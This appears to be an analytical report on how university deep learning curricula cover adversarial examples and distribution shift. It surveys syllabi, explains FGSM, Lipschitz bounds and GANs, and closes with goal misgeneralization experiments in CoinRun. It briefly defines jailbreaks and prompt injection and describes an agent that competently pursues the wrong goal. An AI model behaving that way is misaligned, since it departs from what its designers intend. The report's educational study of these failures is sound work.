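Here $f$ is the model, and $A$ pastes the patch $p$ onto the image $x$ at location $l$ after applying a transformation $t$, such as a rotation. Because the attacker averages over many images, positions and angles, one patch can work in scenes the attacker has never seen. The patch can be as noticeable as the attacker likes. Shafi's example is a sticker that makes a classifier label any picture as a toaster.

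The deep learning course in Czech Technical University's *Lectures Syllabus 2026* also has a lecture on April 22 with "adversarial patterns" in its title, which may mean adversarial examples. The lecture covers biases and security too.

Other courses pair adversarial examples with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has a generator $G$, which turns random numbers $z$ into images, and a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an image is real. The two networks train against each other:

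$$\min_G\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Adversarial training has the same form as the training of a generative adversarial network (GAN), with a maximum inside a minimum. Its opponent is a search for harmful changes to existing examples, while the opponent of a GAN's generator is another network. The two are easy to teach together because they share this form and the word "adversarial".

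In Stanford's *Syllabus* (2026) for CS230, a general deep learning course, the fourth of nine classroom lectures is "Adversarial Robustness and Generative Models". An earlier version of the lecture had the same pairing, according to notes by a blogger, bpben, which describe attacks on image classifiers and then GANs. The notes present GANs as a product of research into the classifiers' weaknesses, which is at best a simplification, since GANs were designed to generate realistic data.

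Boston University's DS 542 does the same. According to DL4DS's *Lectures*, lecture 20 introduces adversarial inputs before it "dives into" GANs. The reading list starts with the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues and includes *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which argued in 2019 that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people can't see.

Several courses still group adversarial examples with visualization, as Stanford originally did. In UMass' *COMPSCI 682 Neural Networks*, the lecture for April 2, 2026 is "Adversarial examples, texture synthesis, style transfer", two days after one on visualizing networks. *Interpretability* (Farhadi and Pratt, 2026), a University of Washington lecture, has five slides on fooling images out of about 70 or more. Stanford's CS231n also still lists adversarial examples.

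Three schedules list neither topic: the University of Illinois' *Spring 2026 CS444/ECE494 Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2026), Georgia Tech's *CS 4644 / 7643 Deep Learning* (2026), and the fall 2025 schedule for CS 182 at UC Berkeley. Georgia Tech is the least certain case because its schedule gives only the general subject of each assignment. It once used the Stanford homework in which students fool a network, and its current assignment on convolutional networks could still include that exercise.

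| Course | Term | Adversarial examples | Distribution shift | Time allotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT 6.7960 | Fall 2025 | Yes | Yes | One of 24 lectures, for both |
| Northeastern DS 4400 (Shafi) | Spring 2026 | Yes | Not in this lecture | One lecture |
| Czech Technical University | Spring 2026 | Yes | Not listed | One of three topics in one of 13 lectures |
| Stanford CS230 | Fall 2026 | Yes | Not listed | One of two topics in one of nine lectures |
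| Boston University DS 542 (DL4DS) | Spring 2026 | Yes | Not listed | Start of one of 26 lectures |
| UMass 682 | Spring 2026 | Yes | Not listed | One of three topics in a 75-minute lecture |
| Stanford CS231n | Spring 2026 | Yes | Not listed | One of six topics in one of 18 lectures |
| Washington (Farhadi and Pratt) | Winter 2026 | Yes | Not in this lecture | Five slides |
| University of Illinois CS444 | Spring 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | None listed |
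| UC Berkeley CS 182 | Fall 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | None listed |
| Georgia Tech CS 4644/7643 | Fall 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | None listed |

Eight of the eleven courses teach adversarial examples, but only MIT's mentions distribution shift by name. By this count, only adversarial examples are standard. The gap may be smaller in the classroom, because adversarial examples need their own name, while a teacher can discuss distribution shift in a lecture on evaluation or fine-tuning without putting it on the schedule.

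Distribution shift gets more time in courses about practice. Carnegie Mellon's 10-718, which follows a machine learning project from problem formulation onward, gives it two lectures, on February 10 and 12 (CMU, 2026). That is more time than the MIT course gives it, but students can complete a degree's core deep learning course without taking 10-718.

### How much time they have lost

In 2024, adversarial examples were one of three items in the visualization lecture of Stanford's CS231n. By 2025, the course had combined visualization with object detection and image segmentation in a single lecture, where adversarial examples were one of six items. That lecture's entry is the same in the 2026 schedule, and the readings listed beside it are all about detection and segmentation.

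If the six items got equal time, adversarial examples would take about 13 minutes of an 80-minute class, or 0.9% of the course's lecture time. By the same calculation, they took up about 8% in 2017, when Goodfellow gave a full guest lecture. These figures are rough because the lecturer may not divide the time equally, but an unequal split wouldn't explain such a large decline. The course now has lectures on training across many machines, combining vision and language, and models that predict how a scene will develop.

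The University of Illinois offers a cleaner comparison because Svetlana Lazebnik taught both versions of its course. *Spring 2021 CS 498 Introduction to Deep Learning* (2021) has a 75-minute lecture on adversarial examples, between one on visualization and two on GANs. By 2026, all four were gone from the schedule, along with the lectures on self-supervised learning, variational autoencoders (another way to generate images), reinforcement learning and societal impacts.

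The new version gives four of its 25 teaching sessions to transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and four to diffusion models and image generation. Diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise, were not on the 2021 schedule. The new version also has three sessions for exam review.

Competition for time explains the loss of adversarial examples better than the change in course title, from an introduction to deep learning to deep learning for computer vision. Most of the classic work on adversarial examples is about images, so a narrower focus on vision should have made the topic more relevant. Lazebnik removed a large block of material, and adversarial examples were a small part of it. Another University of Illinois schedule for the same kind of course, the undated *Schedule (tentative)*, also omits both topics. It has a session on GANs, so a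 course that keeps GANs may still leave out adversarial examples.

The largest change is at UC Berkeley. In 2021, CS 182 had a lecture on adversarial examples and a discussion section on "GANs & Adversarial Attacks". In spring 2022, it had three lectures on distribution shift, robustness and adversarial examples. The fall 2025 schedule has no lectures on these topics. It has six sessions on optimization, three on transformers and two on state-space models (an alternative to transformers for processing sequences). The course page says that the material can change substantially between semesters and that "It isn't 2015 anymore". Much of the teaching happens on a whiteboard, so published slides would not show for certain whether either topic came up.

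A part of the mathematics has probably survived there in another role. The fall 2025 sessions treat optimization from a "locally linear perspective", the same approximation that leads to FGSM. Suppose one may change each parameter by at most $\varepsilon$ and wants the loss to fall as far as possible. If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the best step is

$$\Delta\theta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\theta\,\ell)$$

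This update rule is FGSM with parameters in place of pixels and a minus sign in front. A student who has learned it could derive the attack in one line, but may not have been told that the attack exists.

At Washington, Krishna (2025) used a set of slides on adversarial examples in *Interpretability* in April 2025, and Farhadi and Pratt used the same slides in January 2026. The first slide gives the Stanford recipe for fooling a network. Two more show pictures, and the second of these refers students to Goodfellow's 2017 lecture. The last two cover attacks on person detectors and self-driving cars, as well as universal perturbations, where one fixed change fools a network on many different images. The slides have no attack formula, threat model or defense, so students who want those have to watch Goodfellow's lecture.

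Krishna taught the interpretability lecture again in June 2026, this time with Amita Kamath, and it no longer included adversarial examples. The lecture, *Interpretability* (Krishna and Kamath, 2026), still covered saliency maps and the method of generating an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, which Li and Karpathy had applied to photographs in 2015 to fool networks. Instead of fooling images, it covered newer ways of examining large models, including probing, which trains a small classifier on a model's internal signals to find out what information they contain, and the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break those signals into separately understandable features.

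The lecture covered distribution shift somewhat better. To show that saliency maps can expose a spurious correlation, Krishna and Kamath used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the most important pixels turned out to be in the background. They also described ImageNet-W, a test that adds watermarks to pictures to see whether a network's predictions change. Researchers ran it after a saliency method suggested that a network recognized cartons by a watermark common in its training photographs of cartons. This check is important because a saliency map alone can mislead. Many methods produce maps that look the same even after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers.

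The lecture also used the idea of out-of-distribution inputs to criticize tools that explain a prediction by covering parts of the image with gray patches and recording how the prediction changes. A photograph with gray patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may react to the patches themselves.

Nothing else on Washington's spring 2026 schedule names either topic, though the lecture titles are broad enough that a lecture could include a few slides on one. Coverage also depends on who is teaching. Farhadi and Pratt's version was only four months older, so adversarial examples could easily return the next time they teach the course.

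### What the textbooks contain

Textbooks give distribution shift more space than the course schedules do. Kevin Murphy's *Probabilistic Machine Learning: Advanced Topics* (2023) has a chapter on handling data that don't all come from one distribution, which is mostly about distribution shift and ends with adversarial examples. *Foundations of Computer Vision* (2024), by Antonio Torralba, Phillip Isola and William Freeman, has a chapter on data bias and shift, followed by one on training for robustness. *Dive into Deep Learning* also has a section on shift, as described earlier.

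Adversarial examples appear in more books, but under different headings. *Deep Learning* (2016), by Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, discusses adversarial training in its chapter on regularization, which covers methods that help a model do better on new data. This fits Goodfellow's early finding that adversarial training could lower the error on ordinary digits. *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* (2024), by Christopher Bishop and Hugh Bishop, briefly covers adversarial attacks in its chapter on convolutional networks, next to saliency maps, which is where CS231n first put them. Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) mentions them in a late chapter on why deep learning works.

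The different headings suggest that authors agree students should learn about adversarial examples but disagree about what the examples illustrate. Authors have presented them as a training method, a by-product of visualization, and a puzzle about generalization. Readers don't need to think about attackers or safety under any of these headings.

Courses do not necessarily teach a topic because a textbook covers it. The undated Illinois schedule recommends the Bishops' book and an earlier volume by Murphy but lists neither topic. Boston University's course follows Prince's book closely, often a chapter per lecture, but it assigns research papers for adversarial inputs. The only chapter it lists for that day is the one on GANs.

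Teachers can also choose individual subsections of a textbook. Georgia Tech's *CS7643 Deep Learning* (2026), the syllabus for the university's online course, uses the Bishops' book as the course text and postpones two subsections from the first week to the third. A teacher this selective can leave out a short part on adversarial attacks without changing the rest of the course. UC Berkeley's *Introduction to Deep Learning* (2026) lists the Bishops' book, Goodfellow's and *Dive into Deep Learning*, which give students easy access to both topics, but all the readings are optional.

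### Are attacks on language models taking over the time?

Language models have their own versions of these attacks. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model answers it despite being trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads it follows them.

The core courses show little sign of covering attacks on language models. The schedules at Illinois, Georgia Tech and Berkeley are filled with transformers, optimization, image generation, three-dimensional vision and reinforcement learning, and none has a session on such attacks. The new material at Washington is about understanding models and doesn't involve an attacker.

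CS230 comes closest to a replacement. It has a lecture planned for October 2026 on interpretability, fairness and the governance of language models, in addition to its lecture on adversarial robustness. In 2025, Katanforoosh opened *What's Going On Inside My Model?* with a case in which students are training a language model with 200 billion parameters. Overnight, a new version has become worse at some reasoning tests, easier to jailbreak and slower when it uses tools. Students have to say what evidence they would look at first.

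One suggested check is whether the mix of training data has changed. If the new data contains less computer code and more social media posts, for example, the model may do worse on coding tests. This resembles distribution shift, except that the change is between the training data for two versions of the model. The lecture also lists jailbreak attempts among the standard pre-release tests. The case thus includes both older topics as things an engineer monitors, but it doesn't cover FGSM or importance weights.

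Security courses have taken up the new attacks much more readily. The 2026 slides for Berkeley's Computer Science 161 list data poisoning as an attack on training, and prompt injection, jailbreaking and "other adversarial examples" as attacks on a finished model. By this wording, prompt injection and jailbreaking are also adversarial examples, and the altered photograph is one kind among several. The same lecture divides threats into attacks on AI, attacks that use AI, and attacks by AI, which it labels misalignment.

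Stanford's *AI security*, an undated lecture from the university's security course, still includes an altered photograph of a tabby cat that is classified as guacamole with 100% confidence. Its outline lists prompt injection next. At the University of Chicago, Ho and Cash (2026), in *AI/ML & Security + Course Wrap-up*, covered attacks on the machine learning pipeline and then the security of language models and agents. They credit their slides to Dan Boneh and Raluca Ada Popa, so this material seems to be spreading by copying, as CS231n's did. But it is spreading through security courses, so deep learning students who don't take one may miss it.

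Electives on safety can go further. In a fall 2025 UC San Diego course on generative AI safety, *Data Poisoning* (Wang, 2025) recaps a lecture that went from adversarial examples in text to jailbreaks and prompt injection. The students then continued with the same family of attacks.

A standard version is more likely to appear in general courses on language models, since their students already know how such models work. The evidence from these courses is mixed. The University of Washington's *NLP and LMs* (2026) covers evaluation and safety together in one of its ten weekly sessions, each nearly three hours long. Sala's *Last Lecture* (2026), which ended a Wisconsin course on foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on), listed safety and diffusion models among the topics the class had not had time to cover.

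## Why were they easy to add?

Adversarial examples were easy to add mainly because an attack uses gradients that students have just learned to compute, and because it produces a surprising result in a short exercise. The material was also online while other universities were still building their courses. Distribution shift had these advantages to a lesser degree, and it seems to have been added mostly to courses whose instructors had done research on it.

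These are four of seven plausible explanations. Several could be true at once, but they lead one to expect different things.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| The topic reuses mathematics the course already teaches | Lecturers present it as another application of that mathematics |
| It comes with a cheap exercise that is easy to grade | The exercise spreads with the topic, and topics without one spread less |
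| Success is a number | Other topics with a clear score spread equally well |
| Its researchers also teach | Coverage depends on who is teaching |
| It matters to industry and security | Lecturers stress attackers and products, and the most useful topics get the most time |
| It demands no position on values or on future AI | Technical topics spread, and topics that raise moral questions don't |
| It arrived while courses were new and instructors were copying each other | Early courses have it, and later topics struggle to get in |

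The evidence can't fully separate the possible causes. Adversarial examples and distribution shift both made it into courses, so any feature they share can look like a cause. Comparing them with topics that spread less helps, but there are only a few such topics. Several possible causes also arrived together. Stanford's 2015 course had the gradient lecture, the exercise and the public slides, so nobody knows how widely the topic would have spread with only one of them.

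Syllabi also list topics without giving reasons. *More Than “If Time Allows”* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020), a study of ethics in AI courses, cautions that a topic missing from a syllabus may still come up in class.

### A new use for gradients

Some lecturers came close to giving a reason in their slides. In *Optimizing the Input*, a 2019 lecture at the University of Toronto, Grosse and Ba pointed out that students could already have computed the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, "but we never made use of this". They offered "lots of fun things" to do with it, including adversarial inputs. Solberg's 2019 lecture at the University of Oslo, *Network visualizaton and adverserial fooling*, described the day's plan as "making new use of gradients".

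In a lecture for Brown University's deep learning course, Ewing (2025) likewise presented training and attacking as nearly the same procedure, applied first to the weights and then to the input. The idea extends to a whole course in UC Santa Barbara's *CMPSC 291A*, an elective on adversarial machine learning whose topics, according to its description, share "very similar learning, computation, and optimization foundations".

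The explanation fits where the topic sits in these courses, although a lecturer may have chosen it for some other reason and called it a new use of gradients to make a smooth transition. It fits adversarial examples much better than distribution shift. Anyone who has taught backpropagation has taught nearly everything an attack requires. Correcting for a shift means introducing a second distribution, an assumption about how it relates to the first, and a way to estimate the ratio of the two. Students already know the kind of classifier that estimates the ratio, but the reasoning around it is new to them.

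Distribution shift connects more naturally to the lesson on test sets. Ewing used that connection to explain adversarial attacks, which break the assumption that test data resemble training data.

However, familiar mathematics isn't enough to keep a topic in a course. Berkeley's fall 2025 course taught the approximation behind FGSM but had no lecture on attacks.

### Similar topics that spread less

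Certified robustness means proving that no change to the input within some limit can alter the model's answer. It also builds on standard material, but few core courses seem to teach it. Ewing's did, under the name "provably robust networks".

The proof starts from how much each layer can stretch a change to its input. Multiplying by a weight matrix stretches a vector by at most the matrix's largest singular value, $\sigma$. The usual activation function, ReLU, never stretches anything, because its slope is at most 1. For a network $f$ with $k$ layers, the stretching factors multiply:

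$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|\delta\|_2, \qquad L=\sigma_1\sigma_2\cdots\sigma_k$$

A function with such a bound is called Lipschitz continuous. Suppose the right class scores 5 points above every other class. An attacker can lower that score and raise another at the same time, which adds a factor of $\sqrt2$. No change to the input smaller than $5/(\sqrt2\,L)$ can therefore alter the answer.

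But $L$ can be huge. If ten layers can each double the size of a change, $L$ is $2^{10}=1{,}024$, and the guarantee covers only changes smaller than about 0.0035, while the FGSM attack on handwritten digits had a size of 7. Ewing taught a remedy called spectral normalization, which reduces $L$ to 1 by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value. But Ewing warned that this restricts the network, which may no longer learn well, and that it makes models only slightly more robust.

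Certified robustness uses the chain rule and linear algebra, produces a number, and requires no value judgments. But it doesn't reward students quickly. They do more work than an exercise in fooling a network requires, and end up with either a tiny guarantee or a weaker network.

Out-of-distribution detection is an even closer comparison. The score that Zhang taught at Berkeley in 2022 takes one line to write and uses only the probabilities a classifier already produces. Students could run a trained network on familiar and unfamiliar images and count how often the unfamiliar ones score as more suspicious. This exercise requires about as few resources as fooling a network and is just as easy to grade, yet detection seems to be much less common in core courses. The University of Illinois gave adversarial examples a full lecture in 2021, but its schedule had no entry for detection, certified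 robustness or distribution shift.

| Topic | Familiar mathematics | Quick, gradable exercise | Numerical score | Avoids questions of value | Widely copied material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution shift | Partly | Hard to design | Yes | Mostly | Some slides |
| Certified robustness | Mostly | Possible, but slower | Yes | Yes | None known |
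| Out-of-distribution detection | Yes | Possible | Yes | Yes | None known |
| AI ethics | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | No | None known |

All four technical topics have a numerical score, so that can't explain why adversarial examples spread furthest. The exercise explanation should also give more weight to exercises that already exist and work, because they help a busy instructor much more than ones that still have to be written. Surprise may also matter, since people expect a model to struggle with strange images but not to call a school bus an ostrich.

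A score is also more helpful for teaching attacks than defenses, because a teacher can check a successful attack by running the model once, while no single test can confirm a defense. Solberg's slides suggest attacking a set of handwritten digits with limits from 0 to 0.25 and recording the accuracy at each limit, which gives a clear curve. A good score for a defense may mean only that the student's attack was weak. Grosse and Ba told students that, within days, other researchers had broken seven of eight defenses accepted at a leading 2018 conference.

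Security teachers have used this advantage to teach a different kind of attack, tampering with a model's training data. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) built two capture-the-flag challenges on this attack, in which success reveals a secret string that a computer can check. They surveyed students at Carnegie Mellon and concluded that the format got students interested in such threats.

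### Did industry or security drive it?

Concern about security came too late to explain why adversarial examples first entered courses. On one slide, Grosse and Ba summarized the field's attitude as "ha ha, how cute!" in 2013 and "serious security threat" in 2018. Stanford started teaching the topic in 2015, in a lecture that didn't mention attackers.

Some instructors who do discuss attackers give a different, scientific reason for teaching the topic, which would hold even if there were no attackers. Ewing opened with a stop sign that a network classifies as a yield sign, and explained how to attack a model without access to its gradients. But Ewing also told students that most models will never face an attack, and asked whether attacks don't still "tell us something new about our models". If a tiny amount of noise can change the answer, the network can't be recognizing stop signs the way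 people do.

There is also little sign that employers were asking for these skills. Kakkad and colleagues cite a study by Boenisch and colleagues, which interviewed 72 participants and found that machine learning practitioners had little awareness of security and privacy threats because they gave priority to making things work. In their own survey of 12 professionals, Kakkad and colleagues tested whether people's backgrounds were related to their concern about attacks on machine learning. They reported a relationship for the two measures of security background (p-values of 0.017 and 0.035) but not for the two measures of machine learning background (0.101 and 0.056). The survey agrees with the interviews, but it is weak evidence because one different answer among 12 people could move a result across the usual threshold of 0.05, and because some of the recruitment took place at a conference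 for women in cybersecurity.

The industry explanation fits distribution shift less well. Distribution shift affects ordinary products that nobody is attacking, and Carnegie Mellon's course on practical machine learning has two lectures on it. Yet it appears on far fewer core course schedules than adversarial examples do. If usefulness to industry decided what those courses teach, we would expect the reverse. Prompt injection is a pressing problem for companies that use language models, but it has mostly stayed in security courses. Industrial importance probably helps a lecturer justify a topic, but it doesn't seem to decide which topics are included.

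### Does it help to avoid questions of value?

Ethics, by comparison, is less common in technical courses. An earlier review of nearly 200 courses in AI, machine learning and data science found that only 12% of the technical courses mentioned an ethics-related topic. Garrett and colleagues drew on that review, then looked closely at 20 such courses. Most put ethics in the last two classes, and one planned to discuss it only "if time allows". *How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and PD, 2026) found AI ethics in 83 of 955 AI-related syllabi from top US universities, or about 9%, and most of those courses gave it one or two sessions.

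These percentages aren't directly comparable to the eight of eleven core courses that recently taught adversarial examples, because that sample was small and not random, and the ethics reviews covered AI courses of every kind.

The most common ethical topics in the 20 courses were bias, fairness and privacy. Garrett and colleagues noted that these are often treated as mathematical concepts in machine learning. Three of the courses taught differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Ethical topics therefore seem more likely to be taught when they can be expressed in formulas. That could be because lecturers can then avoid moral argument, or because formulas fit a mathematical course.

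Reluctance doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to teaching ethics. *Who Teaches AI Ethics?* (Aljedaani, PD and Aljohani, 2026) surveyed 91 US computing instructors and found that they were strongly inclined to include ethics but faced persistent barriers. Instructors who care about ethics may have been more likely to respond, but the survey at least shows that many who want to teach a topic don't manage to.

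The 2021 version of the Illinois course ended with a lecture called "Societal impacts and ethics". The course later dropped both that lecture and the one on adversarial examples when time ran short, so in this case avoiding questions of value wasn't enough to keep adversarial examples on the schedule.

Some people who taught distribution shift did raise such questions. *Dive into Deep Learning* discusses fairness and predictive policing in its section on distribution shift, and Jia taught spurious correlations and fairness in one lecture. An instructor with no interest in AI safety could teach either adversarial examples or distribution shift. This neutrality probably removed a possible objection to adding the topics but didn't give anyone much reason to add them.

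### Who was teaching

Research on syllabi in general supports the idea that instructors matter a great deal. Biasi and Ma (2025), in *Frontier Knowledge in College and Student Success*, compared about 2 million US syllabi with 20 million research articles. They gave each syllabus a score for how up to date it was:

$$\text{frontier proximity}=\frac{\text{average similarity to recent articles}}{\text{average similarity to older articles}}$$

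The differences between courses were large. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the ranking was equivalent to replacing about 79% of a course's content with newer material. Instructors accounted for most of the differences. A course's score usually changed little from year to year but rose sharply when a new instructor took over. Instructors with more publications, citations and grants taught newer material, as did those whose research matched the course. These effects were strongest in graduate courses.

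This fits distribution shift well, since Lipton, Zhang and Beery all researched the topic they taught or wrote about. But the score measures how recent the material is, so it can't show whether instructors favor their own specialty.

Teaching adversarial examples depended less on specialists, so many more instructors could do it. Goodfellow's lectures and textbook helped, but Li and Karpathy were teaching other people's results when they introduced the topic at Stanford. Many of the instructors who reused the Stanford slides weren't known for work on attacks either.

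Biasi and Ma's result may also help explain why courses later cut the topic. FGSM was weeks old when Stanford first taught it. An instructor who takes over a course today and wants to update it will look for newer material.

### New courses and borrowed slides

Deep learning courses were new in 2015, and the people designing them had few earlier courses to follow. *Study helps universities strategize courses on ever-changing topics* (Koon, 2026) describes a similar situation in entrepreneurship education. Doug Hannah and Sioban O'Mahony compared almost 100 entrepreneurship courses and interviewed dozens of educators. Instructors had a huge number of possible topics and usually had to choose among them on their own. Templates were attractive because students could start practicing with them right away. Many of the educators worried that templates would make all courses alike, and Hannah said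 "it's easy to teach to a template and do it poorly".

Stanford's slides and homework gave deep learning instructors material they could borrow. In 2019, Solberg told students in Oslo that there was "no good text for this subject" and directed them to research papers, a 2017 lecture from Stanford's CS231n and Goodfellow's talk. Earlier instructors presumably had no good text either, so borrowing from Stanford must have saved them a lot of work.

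The way academics share teaching material would also have helped. Barker, Hovey and Gruning (2015) interviewed 66 computer science instructors at 36 US institutions for *What Influences CS Faculty to Adopt Teaching Practices?* Those at research universities seemed more likely to get syllabi and ideas from people they knew through research conferences than from colleagues in their own departments. One professor asked a "research superstar" at another university about a teaching method, although colleagues in the professor's own department had published a series of articles on it. Slides from a famous vision group at Stanford would have had the same kind of authority.

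Good timing alone wasn't enough. The older research on distribution shift was also available in 2015, but the Stanford lecture that so many others copied didn't cover the topic.

### What studies of teaching innovations add

Much of the research on why some teaching ideas spread and others don't builds on *Diffusion of Innovations*, a book by the sociologist Everett Rogers. Rogers names five attributes that affect how fast people adopt an innovation. Relative advantage is how much better it is than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits what people already do, and complexity is how hard it is to understand and use. Trialability means people can test it on a small scale first, and observability means others can see the results. Taylor, Spacco and colleagues note in *Propagating the Adoption of CS Educational Innovations* (2018) that researchers still disagree about which attributes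 matter most and whether the same ones matter everywhere.

The best numbers come from physics, where researchers have spent decades promoting alternatives to the lecture. Dancy, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Physics instructors’ knowledge and use of active learning has increased*, compared a 2008 survey of 722 US physics instructors with a 2019 survey of 1,176. The later survey asked about 14 teaching methods, including these five:

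| Method | Instructors who knew of it | Instructors who used it | Fits easily into a lecture course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer Instruction | 89.2% | 60.2% | Yes |
| Computer simulations and animations | 93.0% | 56.3% | Yes |
| Flipped classroom | 91.9% | 31.7% | No |
| Studio teaching | 73.6% | 25.7% | No |
| Just-in-Time Teaching | 81.4% | 25.5% | No |

In Peer Instruction, students answer a multiple-choice question, discuss it in small groups and answer again. In a flipped classroom, they study the material at home and use class time for exercises. Nearly all the instructors had heard of both, but about two thirds of those who knew of Peer Instruction used it, compared with about a third for the flipped classroom. This suggests that compatibility with existing courses matters, because Peer Instruction takes a few minutes of an ordinary lecture, while the flipped classroom requires rebuilding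 the course. The four methods that more than half of the instructors used were all easy to add to a lecture, though methods that depart further from lecturing can produce better learning.

Adversarial examples are compatible in the same way because they fit into an existing lecture on visualization. An instructor can try them with a handful of slides. Dancy, Turpen and Henderson interviewed 15 users of Peer Instruction for *Why Do Faculty Try Research Based Instructional Strategies?* and found that being easy to try was one of their reasons for starting. In *Estimates of Use of Research-Based Instructional Strategies*, Froyd, Borrego and colleagues (2013) found that electrical and computer engineering instructors had very high awareness of new methods, but use ranged from 10% to 70% depending on the method. The instructors' biggest concern was how much class time a method would take. Distribution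 shift is harder to try on a small scale, because an exercise requires a second dataset and a lecture has to explain several kinds of shift.

Adversarial examples may have their greatest advantage in observability. The instructors whom Barker and colleagues interviewed mostly didn't find education research convincing, but they paid close attention to whether students were excited. At one university, students showed off their programmed robots in the dormitory halls, which created huge demand for the introductory course. Similarly, a picture of a bus that a network classifies as an ostrich is easier to show to friends than a drop in accuracy on photographs from a different hospital.

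These studies may not fully apply to adversarial examples, because most of them are about how instructors teach rather than what they teach. Taylor and colleagues make this distinction and note that computer science instructors may have more freedom over methods than over content, which committees and colleagues can restrict. One professor told Barker and colleagues that it would be "a big problem" if students reached the next course unable to write a loop. Such restrictions were probably weaker for deep learning courses in 2015, which were too new for many later courses to depend on them.

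A topic can be easy to drop for the same reasons it is easy to try. In the 2008 physics survey, 32% of the instructors who had tried at least one of the new methods had since stopped using all of them. By 2019 the figure was 5%. Dancy and colleagues think better support for instructors helped. They cite a program at the University of British Columbia in which specialists worked alongside instructors, and only one of 70 instructors stopped using the new methods. Adversarial examples needed no such support to get into a course, but little keeps them there, because the instructor of the next course is unlikely to notice that students have never fooled a network.

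## What is left out when they are taught as ordinary technical problems?

A student who learns about FGSM and covariate shift learns that a high test score doesn't establish that a model has learned the intended behavior. This is a basic point in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. The courses usually don't teach that a system can stay fully competent in a new setting and still fail because it has learned the wrong goal.

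The two topics do teach more than techniques, because both make students think about worst cases and unfamiliar conditions, where good average performance is a poor guide. In the slides for the 2024 USC lecture on adversarial examples, Jia asked whether models are "learning shortcuts rather than actually solving the task", which is close to a question about alignment. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. A student who raises a network's "ostrich" score until it mislabels a bus has seen an example of this law, which applies equally to learned reward functions.

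### A competent agent with the wrong goal

These lessons leave out a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. A program can generate any number of levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few.

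During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The agent's only reward was 10 points for collecting it, and it learned to finish these levels reliably. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place it could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

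This isn't reward hacking, because the reward was correct throughout and the agent got a low score in the test. "Get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behavior in every training level, so the training reward gave no information about which of the two the agent had learned.

Even "go right" was a guess at first, because the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end. To check, the researchers made the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, so the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

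In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the designers cared about shape rather than color, and nothing in the training data showed which they wanted.

### Why the usual definitions miss it

Moving the coin is a covariate shift under the standard classification, because the agent sees new screen layouts but the coin still earns 10 points. A course would measure the damage as a rise in error or a drop in reward, which doesn't distinguish between two very different failures.

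Suppose one agent dies at an obstacle in 70 of 100 test levels and collects the coin in the other 30. A second agent never dies, but it runs past the coin in 70 levels and touches it by chance in the other 30. At 10 points per coin, both average 3 points per level. The first agent needs to get better at the game, but the second already plays well, and more skill might only get it to the wrong place faster.

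Langosco and colleagues considered a competent agent with the wrong goal potentially more dangerous than an incompetent agent. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent one can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad situations.

To separate the two, they compared two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through a level. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal $R$, and the other is that it is following some fixed rule $d$ without a goal:

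$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and the first probability is, on average, higher than the second. In a small grid world, an agent that walked efficiently to where its target used to be had a 0.9999 probability of pursuing a goal. An agent that got stuck when its starting position changed had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings, so for now the definition is more useful for thinking clearly than for testing real systems.

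This also helps explain why courses built around image classifiers don't cover the distinction. The closest topic they teach is spurious correlation. But if a pneumonia detector relies on metal tokens in the X-ray, there is no obvious way to tell whether it is bad at finding pneumonia or good at finding tokens. Langosco and colleagues noted that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate in models that only predict labels.

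### Remedies that students could recognize

More varied training levels help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. In both cases, the researchers already knew the coin's position was the misleading feature. *CoinRun* (2023) presented a method that needs no reward information from the new levels, though the agent keeps learning while it plays them.

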